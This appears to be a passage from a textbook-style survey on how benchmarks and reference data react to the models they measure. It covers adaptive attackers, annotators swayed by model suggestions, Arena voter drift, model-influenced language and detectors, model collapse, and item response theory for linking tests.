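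The test worked well on simulated data, especially with longer periods between swaps, but it gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs where the predictions had no effect. It would also be expensive for a fraud team, which would have to approve some payments it believed were fraudulent. Applying the arbitrary predictions to only some cases reduces this cost but makes a reaction harder to detect.

### What to report about attackers

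A score against a fixed set of attacks is R(θ, D), where D predates θ, the system being tested. If the attacks were designed for an earlier system φ, the score is R(θ, D(φ)), and θ may do well only because its weaknesses differ from φ's. The score estimates performative risk, R(θ, D(θ)), only if attackers targeted θ and had time to finish adapting to it. A test report should therefore state whether attackers targeted θ and how long they had.

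A report of the test should also state what the attackers knew about the system. In Kenya, the same kind of rule performed 23% worse once people knew how it worked, so a test against uninformed attackers can overstate the robustness of a system whose workings may leak.

The limits on attackers matter just as much, including which changes they could actually make. *FraudBench* (2026) compares attacks without limits, attacks filtered afterwards to remove the impossible ones, and attacks kept within realistic limits from the start. The second method can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose 100 altered transactions fool a fraud detector, but 95 of them require changing the age of an account, which an attacker can't do. Removing those leaves five successes, but an attacker who had searched only among possible changes might have found 50.

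Even without attacks, the choice of test data can inflate a score. *DRMD* (2025) lists the standard rules for malware tests: training samples must be older than the test samples, the test samples must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic. *LAMDA* deliberately departs from the last rule by aiming for equal numbers of harmful and harmless apps. If only one app in ten were malware, the detector's miss and false-alarm rates for 2013–14 would give an F1 of about 88 instead of 97.5. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that data collected at a single moment cannot show decline over time, however one splits them.

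A useful report on a spam filter might give two results: the filter stopped 97% of last year's spam, and it stopped 80% of the messages from ten paid testers who could see which messages got through, had a week to adapt, and could change up to four words per message.

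## Human reference data that models have altered

Unlike attackers, people who produce reference answers with a model's help usually create positive feedback, so the model agrees with the references more and more without improving.

Suppose Model A's labels match those of unaided annotators on 70% of items, Model B's match on 75%, and the two models match each other on 60%. The organisers then show the annotators A's labels, which the annotators accept on a random 40% of items, and they label the rest as before. A's score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%, while B's falls to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 69%. B now trails A by 13 points, although it is still better at matching unaided annotators.

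### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, annotators marked which themes from a fixed list came up in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked without AI suggestions, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

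Majorities in the control group, which did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, chose 40% of them. In the groups that saw the suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. If these groups would have chosen the same 40% unaided, they accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions they would otherwise have rejected. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

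GPT-4's F1 score was 47 out of 100 against the control group's labels and 79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's own labels were the same, so the 32-point difference came entirely from the human labels. The open model Llama 3.1's score rose from 44 to 79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead.

Because the experiment had a control group, it is good evidence that the suggestions caused the change, at least for crowdworkers on an ambiguous task. Experts might defer less. The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, since the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed. But the suggestions did change how common some themes appeared to be in the conversations. For example, the number of excerpts labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

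The usual quality checks would not have caught the problem. Annotators failed about as many attention checks with suggestions as without them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted them, and researchers normally take high agreement as a sign of reliability.

Unlike Model B, a rival model can gain from this. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama's F1 was 62, compared with 44 when the labels came from unaided people. References that drift towards one company's model can therefore raise the scores of other models that make similar judgements.

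Some annotators use models without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models for tasks that required writing text.

### Voters who become harder to please

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

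The trend remained after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the website. It also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. A change in the judges is therefore the most likely explanation.

The study is observational, so it is less clear whether better models caused that change. Voters were not noticeably harsher just after the site had shown them a strong model, which counts against a quick effect. Better models may still have raised expectations slowly, but the data can't separate this from the effect of everything else people heard about AI in those 16 months.

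If models did raise the standard, the feedback on this measure is negative. An average model from the August 2024 votes would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so that share alone would have shown no progress. The ranking was steadier, in that the stronger model's share of the 2024 votes that picked a winner did not change.

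Voters could also come to like the style of the models they use, which would raise those models' scores. The Arena records don't include the text of the answers, so they can't be used to detect such a shift in taste, and nobody seems to have measured one directly elsewhere.

### Human language and the detectors trained on it

Models' influence on people is easier to show in speech than in writing, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined 737,083 hours of largely spontaneous podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended with data up to April 2026). For each word that ChatGPT overuses, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

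In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was used about 44% more than its comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The timing suggests that ChatGPT caused the rise, as does the stronger effect for the words it favoured most. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) also found more of these words in unscripted speech after 2022, with no such shift in their synonyms, but they did not conclude what caused the increase.

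An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives firmer evidence about individuals. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When the players later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment lasted a single session, so it can't show how long the habit persists.

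The feedback can also reverse. In the last six months of the podcast data, "delve" was about 15% less common than its comparison in science and technology podcasts. By then, people had come to see the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped overusing it. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", remained more common than before.

It is hard to tell from a text whether its writer has picked up a model's style or pasted in the model's words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared over 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes broadly matched those that models make when they edit human passages. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that student reports had become more like model text, most likely because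 students were consulting models. Both comparisons suggest that models' wording is entering human documents, but neither shows that people write differently when they work without a model.

This matters for benchmarks of AI-text detectors, which need examples of human writing. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, give a simple limit. If a test contains equal numbers of human and machine texts, no detector's accuracy can exceed

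(1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. If the distance shrinks from 0.9 to 0.6, the limit falls from 95% to 80%. The same drift would raise the score of a text generator that an evaluator judges by how human its output looks.

But ordinary changes in language also make detectors less accurate. Ren and colleagues trained one on scientific abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but 73.4% of those from 2020. Chatbots can't have caused this decline because they weren't yet in wide use. In the theory's terms it is outside change, and a similar decline after 2022 would not by itself be evidence of feedback.

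In text written after 2022, it is hard to separate model use from human writing that resembles a model's. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but flagged 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the later flags may be correct, and others may be mistakes about people who wrote without a model.

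Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts before and after professional editing. Editing moved one detector's scores, which run from 0 to 1, towards "human" by an average of 0.130 for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, but by only 0.031 for those from 2023 to 2025. Park and colleagues, one of whom works for the editing company, take the weaker effects after 2022 as a sign that recent writing is closer to what detectors learned from. But the recent manuscripts may contain model-written text, so the study can't show that authors' own style changed. Nobody seems to have measured how detectors are affected by text that people write without a model's help but in a style influenced by models.

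### Forecasting baselines

Forecasting benchmarks often compare models with a panel of people or with prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. If traders or panelists consult models, the human baseline becomes partly a model forecast. No field study appears to have measured how much this has changed market prices or the forecasts of human panels.

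Laboratory evidence gives reason to expect models to affect human forecasts and market prices. *Programming Prescience* (2026) reports earlier findings that people assisted by AI forecast at least as well as people working alone. In a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices tracked an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But in another simulation, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the model traders tended to be wrong on the same questions. Prices in a market with many such traders could be more accurate on average and still reflect the models' shared mistakes.

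The effect on a benchmark depends on what it treats as correct. Once an event has happened, a benchmark can score forecasts against the outcome. Before that, some benchmarks score models by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model can then get a perfect score by looking up the crowd's forecast. If the crowd has also been consulting models, a mistake shared by the crowd and the model being tested counts as correct.

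The same paper proposes scoring a model by its advantage over the crowd. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives an example using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast. On one set of questions, market prices alone scored 0.096, and the *AIA Forecaster* system scored 0.075 when it could see those prices. An earlier system that also had the prices scored 0.109, so it would have done better by copying them.

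The advantage can shrink for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. If traders adopted that forecasting system and the score of market prices improved to 0.080, the system's lead would fall from 0.021 to 0.005, even if its forecasts were as accurate as before. Its forecasts would also agree more closely with the baseline.

### Models trained on what earlier models wrote

Model-written data can also end up in training sets. In 2024, Shumailov and co-authors warned that repeated training on generated text leads to "model collapse", in which some kinds of text disappear from a model's output. Sampling can cause this. A phrase that occurs in one text out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 texts. If the next model learns only from a sample without the phrase and never produces it, no later model in the chain can learn it.

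Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied in the same year that developers don't usually throw away their old data. If the original human texts stay in the training set, later models can still learn rare phrases that earlier models lost. Hardt cites their work among results showing that fresh or retained human data can prevent collapse. Hardt also extends the stable-signal theory to language models, with the distribution of human text as the stable signal.

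Let P\* be the probability that human writers put a certain word next in a given context, and let Pₜ be the model's probability in round t. A share h of each new training set is fresh human text, and the latest model wrote the rest. With unlimited data and perfect training, the next model reproduces the mixture:

Pₜ₊₁ = h·P\* + (1 − h)·Pₜ

This is the update rule of the one-number benchmark with b = 1 − h, so the share of the original gap between the model and human text that remains after t rounds is (1 − h)ᵗ.

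Suppose people use "delve" in 2% of the places where it would fit, and the first model uses it in 10%. If a fifth of each later training set is human text and the rest comes from the previous model, the next three models use the word 8.4%, 7.1% and 6.1% of the time. After ten rounds of training, the rate is 2.9%. Cutting the gap between models and people a hundredfold takes 21 rounds, or 90 if only 5% of the text is human. With no human text, every model stays at 10%. The calculation ignores sampling error, so this last case doesn't include model collapse.

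The first model's influence can disappear even if the human share shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Hardt proved that if every training set contains some model-written text, the influence disappears exactly when the human shares add up to infinity over all rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. But with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original gap remains forever, and "delve" in the example would never fall below 6%.

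Keeping old generated data slows the process down. Suppose the first model learned from 100 units of text, and each round adds 20 units of human text and 80 from the latest model to a pool that the developer never empties. The first round's human text is 10% of the pool, the second round's is 6.7% and the tenth's is 1.8%. After ten rounds the model still uses "delve" 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% when the developer discards old data. In general, the gap shrinks roughly like

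1 / tʰ

where h is the human share of each addition. With h = 0.2, a hundredfold cut would take about 14 billion rounds.

This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and co-authors, because keeping old human text protects rare phrases, whereas keeping old model text preserves the first model's habits. If the original pool were entirely human-written, Hardt's calculation would have no gap to remove, however much text later models added.

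All of this assumes that new human text stays as it was, but Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer a reference point independent of models. Suppose writers move a quarter of the way from their old habits towards the latest model. A training set with 20% new human text then contains the equivalent of only 15% text unaffected by the model, and the hundredfold cut takes 29 rounds instead of 21. An evaluator who compared the model with current human writing would also measure only three quarters of its distance from the old standard. If the writers kept their new habits after the model changed, P\* would move, and retraining would no longer lead back to the original.

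### Protecting the reference data

The simplest protection is to use reference data collected before a model's release. Text and labels produced before November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's influence, though they may contain the influence of earlier tools such as machine translation. Older data also goes out of date, as the detector trained on abstracts from 2010 did, so it works better for skills whose standards change slowly, such as arithmetic, than for current slang.

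*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model's forecasts with the last market price before that model's training data end. This is meant to give the crowd and the model similar information, but it also ensures that the model couldn't have influenced the price. It doesn't remove any influence from older models. When nobody had bet by that date, the study used the market's starting probability, which is 50% unless the market's creator changes it, so it isn't really a crowd forecast.

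Votes need a different kind of reference, because nobody can ask a voter from 2023 to judge a model from 2026. An organiser can keep some unchanged models in the comparison and track how verdicts on them change. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on that model. This correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

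People who write new human references need supervision to keep them from using models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reports that blocking copy and paste or showing the task as an image reduces the use of models but doesn't end it. Supervised sessions are stricter but cost more. Ren and colleagues also note that text people write for pay differs from other human writing. Even supervision can't stop people from using words they have already picked up from a chatbot.

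If unaided annotation of the whole benchmark is too expensive, the organisers can have a second group label a random sample without suggestions and publish the model's score on both sets of labels. In the New York experiment, the model would have scored 47 on the unaided labels and 79 on the labels made with suggestions, and readers could have seen how much of the apparent performance came from the suggestions.

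Organisers should disclose which model and version people used to make the references, whether annotators saw the model's answer before giving their own, and how often they changed it. They can't rely on AI-text detectors to reconstruct this later. The 13 detectors that Park and colleagues tested had false-alarm rates ranging from 0% to 100% on manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

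## Separating progress in the models from change in the test

When the models and the test both change between rounds, the change in a benchmark's headline score reflects both. An evaluator can separate the two effects by running the old and new models on both versions of the test. In this invented example, the scores are the share of items each model gets right.

| | Old test | New test | Change in the test |
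|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| New model | 75% | 62% | −13 |
| Change in the model | +15 | +17 | |

The published results show only a 2-point rise, from the old model's 60% on the old test to the new model's 62% on the new one. But the new model scores 15 points higher than the old one on the old test and 17 points higher on the new test. If we change the model first and then the test, the rise is 15 points of progress minus 13 points of hardening. If we change the test first, it is 17 points of progress minus 15 points of hardening. Neither order is more correct, so an evaluator should report both, or average them to get 16 points of progress and 14 points of hardening. Changing the model first gives the earlier split into learning and steering, except that the change in the test now also includes outside change.

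All four scores need to come from the same test set-up. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) reports that four of 12 models could take first place on the same items, depending on the ordering, format and scoring of the questions. With 1,000 items in each test, the headline rise of 2 points has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily be sampling error.

### Leaked items and targeted items

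The 15-point gain overstates the new model's progress if old items have leaked into its training data. Suppose a random fifth of the old test leaked and the new model gets all of those items right. To reach 75% overall, it must have scored 68.75% on the rest. Its real gain on the old test is then about 9 points, and the test became about 7 points harder for this model, rather than 13.

The 17-point gain has a different weakness. If the curator picked some of the new items because the old model failed them, the old model's score of 45% is too low. Suppose such items make up a tenth of the new test, the old model fails them all again, and the new model scores as well on them as on the others. The old model then scored 50% on the remaining items, and the real gain is 12 points. An evaluator who saw gains of 15 and 17 points might take their similarity as confirmation, although both are too high.

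Unreleased old items solve the first problem, and new items that nobody screened with either model solve the second. But developers can still train on similar questions, even when the items are secret. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from leakage and doesn't treat it as malpractice, but shows that it distorts comparisons between models because some developers do more of it than others.

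### Estimating the reaction from successive answers

The two-by-two table shows how much harder the test became. It doesn't show whether the models caused the change. For the one-number benchmark, we have seen that dividing the second change in the model's answer by the first gives the feedback coefficient b. Hardt proved that the same answers also give s, the part of the correct answer that doesn't depend on the model:

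s = f₁ − b·f₀

where f₀ and f₁ are the model's first two answers. On the road where the predicted delays were 0, 10 and 5 minutes, b is −0.5 and s is 10, which together give the stable answer of 6.67. The developer can therefore deploy 6.67 after two refits instead of waiting for the swings to die out. This also works when retraining would never settle, as long as b isn't 1. If the developer uses a penalty δ, the ratio of the two changes has to be multiplied by 1 + δ to give b, and s needs the same correction.

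If all the questions on a test share one b, the developer estimates b by multiplying each question's first change by its second, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared first changes. If b differs between questions, the developer has to estimate it separately for each one.

The estimate of b can be wrong if the environment also drifts. In each row below, the first two answers are 0 and 10, and the road may change before the third answer.

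| What happens | Third answer | Estimated b | True b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| More traffic raises s to 12 | 7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| More traffic raises s to 15 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Drivers ignore the forecast, and s falls to 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first and last rows have identical answers, although drivers react to the forecast in one and ignore it in the other. If nothing else changed, a fourth answer would distinguish them, since it would be 7.5 with the reaction and 5 without it. But Hardt shows that if s and b can both vary over time, successive changes don't determine b without a further assumption about how s and b vary. A yearly benchmark needs three rounds for a single estimate, and few subjects stay the same for that long.

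Noise is another problem, especially in later rounds. The changes on the road halve each round, from 10 minutes to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so a one-minute error that hardly matters at first can soon be as large as the change. In addition to the confidence intervals for retrained models discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues derive intervals for the estimated reaction. Their method requires the developer to choose a formula for the reaction in advance, but it still works if the formula is slightly wrong.

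### Randomising the predictions

Randomly changing the predictions can separate the reaction to them from outside change. Suppose a traffic app tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to add one minute to its forecast or subtract one. If delays are on average one minute shorter on the days with the higher forecast, then raising the forecast by two minutes has shortened the delay by one minute, and b is −0.5. Roadworks and holidays are equally likely to fall on either kind of day, so their effects cancel out on average.

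If delays vary from day to day with a standard deviation of five minutes, the app needs about 2,500 days to estimate b with a standard error of 0.1. Adding or subtracting five minutes instead would cut this to 100 days, but would make the forecasts much worse during the experiment.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* when a developer can use existing records instead of running such an experiment. In most of their examples, the outcome is a function of a person's features plus b times the prediction. If the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, the records don't show what would have happened to those people under a different prediction. The developer then can't distinguish an effect of the prediction from an effect of the features.

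Under squared error, someone who ignores the predictions and learns to forecast outcomes from features alone will still do worse once a new model replaces the old one. The extra error is b² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. With b = −0.5 and predictions that differ by four minutes everywhere, it is 0.25 × 16 = 4.

They proved that the effect of predictions can be recovered in three situations. The first is when the predictions contain some randomness, as in the traffic experiment. The second is when the deployed model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. For example, if income rises in a straight line with experience but the model's predictions follow a curve, any curve in later incomes must come from the predictions. The third is when predictions come in steps, such as "low risk" and "high risk", while the direct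 effect of the features is smooth. A jump in outcomes at the border between two steps is then due to the prediction. Unlike the first situation, the second and third require the effects of the features and the prediction to add up without influencing each other.

The researchers tested this on US census data with a simulated reaction to predictions. They trained a second model to forecast incomes from people's features and the first model's predictions, then checked it on data shaped by a different first model. When the original predictions followed exactly from the features, the second model attributed incomes entirely to the predictions and did worse than it would have without them. The problem went away when the researchers added even a little noise to the predictions, made them more complex, or rounded them. The second model then did as well as one trained directly on the new data.

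The method needs a record of every prediction, which few datasets contain. It also assumes that only outcomes react to predictions, and that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. Traffic violates the last assumption if an app gives drivers different forecasts, because each driver's route changes the delay for the others.

Benchmark organisers could decide at random, for each item, whether annotators see the model's suggestion. The New York labelling experiment used random groups in a similar way. If a curator drops topics once models pass 90% of their questions, comparing what happens to topics with pass rates of 89% and 91% would show the curator's reaction, at least near the cut-off.

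### Detecting change that a model caused

Sometimes an evaluator first needs to know whether predictions cause any reaction at all. The swap test by Gower-Winter and colleagues assigns opposite predictions to different kinds of cases and regularly swaps them. Their main simulations used a stream of 100,000 cases and swapped the predictions every 1,000. The test compared the first 100 cases after each swap with the last 100 before the next, to see whether a kind of case became more or less common depending on the prediction it received.

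When the simulated cases moved away from the predictions, as attackers do, the test raised an alarm in every run where the reaction was fairly strong and in half of the runs where it was a tenth as strong. But its false-alarm rate of up to 20% is far above the 1% significance level the researchers had set, so an organiser should not rely on a single alarm.

Outside change caused few additional false alarms. Sudden outside changes made real reactions harder to find only when the changes came more often than the swaps. The researchers point out that gradual change could also mislead the test if a cluster of cases happened to drift from one group to the other within a period. On credit card data where 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, the test found no reactions at any strength.

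They also tried two standard methods for detecting change. They used ADWIN to monitor the incoming cases. When ADWIN ran alongside a classifier that caused reactions, it detected weaker ones than the swap test did, but it can't distinguish a reaction from outside change. DDM, which monitors the error rate for increases, missed every reaction because the cases were moving towards the classifier's predictions, so the classifier's error rate didn't rise. An evaluator who investigated only falling scores would similarly miss a benchmark's reference answers drifting towards a model's answers.

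Once the model and the data have settled, no passive method can detect the data's reaction to the model, because neither is changing. The reaction may still be strong, and it would reappear if somebody deployed a different model.

### Putting different items on one scale

It is often impossible to complete the two-by-two table, because a company has withdrawn the old model or the organisers have lost the old test. Shared items that no developer has seen can still link the two tests. If last year's winner got 50% of the shared items right and this year's winner gets 65%, the difference can't come from a change in the items.

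Models that took both tests can also link them, which is particularly useful when a score depends on which other models took part. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measures how unusual a language model's one-word answers are compared with those of other models, so a model's score can change when the set of other models changes. The 44 models in two successive versions had similar rankings in both, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order. The second version also had 65 more categories, so the change in the set of models can't be the only reason the rankings differed.

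Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, puts models and items on one scale even if no two models answered the same questions. In its common two-parameter form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and c is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With c = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

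The formula implies that the logarithm of the odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) is c(a − d). We can apply this to the two-by-two table by setting c to 1 and treating all items in a test as equally hard. On the old test, the new model's odds are 3 and the old model's are 1.5. On the new test, they are 1.63 and 0.82. The new model's odds are double the old model's on both tests, so the gain in ability is 0.69 whichever test we use, and the new test is harder by 0.61 for both models. The order of the split mattered only because we were measuring in percentage points. Real results rarely fit this well, partly because real tests mix easy and hard items.

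Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the theory to choose different items for different models. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the answers of 102 language models. To test another model, their method picks the most informative item for the current estimate of its ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats. The information in an item is

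c² × (chance of a right answer) × (chance of a wrong answer)

so the method favours items with high discrimination that the model has about an even chance of getting right.

They tested it on six models at many stages of training, and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten random items and ordinary accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with the formula reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items as well reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items the advantage was much smaller, with average errors of 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places. The method also almost never picked mislabelled items, probably because such items tend to have low discrimination.

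However, the 100 items that best separated the models in *There Is No Neutral Harness* were also more sensitive than average to the test set-up. An evaluator who relies on highly discriminating items therefore has to be especially careful to keep the set-up constant.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks, using a model's score on the benchmark in place of its chance of a right answer. It linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks through 1,324 scores. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing other models relative to them.

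Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of why the same progress can look different on different tests. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI separates models more sharply. When a model improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If a curator replaced WeirdML with ARC-AGI, progress over this range would seem more than twice as fast.

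Epoch AI explains in its *FAQ* that a model's index value may shift slightly when new results for other models come in, even if the model itself has not changed, and that the index overestimates models whose developers optimised them for the benchmarks. The index also describes ability with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted from this number on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

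### When the common scale fails

Item response theory assumes that two models with the same ability have the same chance of getting an item right. Choosing items because one model failed them breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of two equally able models, a test made of A's failures gave A 0% and B 80%. No single difficulty fits both scores if the models are equally able, so the fitted formula would wrongly give B a much higher ability estimate than A.

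The theory also assumes local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its result on one item doesn't help us predict its result on another. A test made of A's failures violates this assumption because the curator chose items that A got wrong. The violation is smaller if A failed by chance and often gets the items right on a second attempt.

An adaptive test like Hofmann and colleagues' also reacts to the model it is testing, but it doesn't have this problem. It chooses each item using the item's estimated properties and the model's earlier answers, before the model has answered it. The researchers also excluded the six test models and their close relatives from the models they used to estimate the items' properties. A curator who screens items with A could similarly estimate their difficulty from other models and leave these items out of A's score.

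The difficulty of very hard items is uncertain even without targeting. If none of the models used to estimate difficulty could solve an item, their results don't show whether it is slightly or far beyond them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly as models improve. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

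If nobody has answered an item yet, one can still predict its difficulty from its text, using older items whose difficulty is known. The textbook chapter *Predictability*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes models that do this. Their predictions would probably be poor for questions that a curator chose because they look easy but models still fail them, such as those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

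### Whether rankings are enough

If model rankings hold when the test changes, much of this work may be unnecessary. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that rankings replicate surprisingly well from one dataset to another while scores don't, and calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. An organiser who only wants to know which model is better could then keep the test fixed instead of changing it in response to models.

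The best evidence comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the ImageNet benchmark. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set, but the models ranked in almost the same order. The size of the drop depended on how the researchers selected the images. On an easier version of the new test set, the 13 best models lost at most one point of top-five accuracy (the share of images for which the correct label is among a model's five best guesses), and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

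In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible, apart from its size and number of classes. The main model designs of the ImageNet era ranked in exactly the same order on it as they had on ImageNet. Because the researchers trained every design from scratch on the new data, their result shows that better designs stay better when all get the same training. They did not test whether finished models keep their ranking when the test items change.

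Language models differ widely in how well their training prepared them for a given benchmark, and benchmarks often rank them differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, two benchmarks put an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties (Kendall's τ = 0.52). After the researchers trained every model on the same material for each benchmark, the average rose to 88% (τ = 0.76). The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models in this way.

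A test can get harder without changing the ranking of models much. *MMGist* (2026) built a benchmark with images and text by cutting a pool of 23,250 items to 7,262, removing saturated items and ones that hardly required looking at the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the full pool and the reduced set was 0.98, and the top three models stayed the same. Rankings were less stable in the filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues, but stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones on the two commonsense datasets, where scores hadn't collapsed towards chance.

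A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a reaction is harmless, because it can hide a large change at the top. Suppose a curator targets the leader of 27 models, which falls from first place to eighth while the next seven each move up one. The rank correlation between the old and new lists would still be 0.98. *MMGist* kept its leader, but someone who saw only the correlation couldn't tell. Correlations can also be high because some models are better at almost everything, as *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out about translated tests.

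With few models, a correlation can depend on a handful of cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes in companies, ranked 12 models in nearly the same order as their forecasts of real changes did, with a correlation of 0.92. Excluding two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

Even a perfect ranking can't settle the question in the two-by-two table, because the new model beats the old one on both tests and a ranking doesn't measure how much better it is. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares a benchmark that ranks models correctly to a compass, because it can guide research without showing that a system is ready for use. A company choosing between two spam filters may need to know only which is better, but to decide whether to rely on one, it needs to know how much spam gets through.

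Fixed tests are therefore reasonable for comparing similarly prepared models, as long as the items don't leak or become too easy. If the test changes in response to models, organisers should check the leader separately. Suppose the other models lose 13 points on average between the old test and the new one, and the leader loses 25. The leader may have lost the extra 12 points because the curator targeted it, because it had trained on leaked old items, or because it was lucky on the old test.

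To find out whether screening lowers a model's score, the curator could toss a coin for each new item to choose whether to screen it with A or B, the top two models. Leaks from the old test and earlier luck affect A's results on both halves of the new test equally. If A scores 20 points lower on the items screened with A than on those screened with B, and B shows the opposite pattern, the screening caused the difference.
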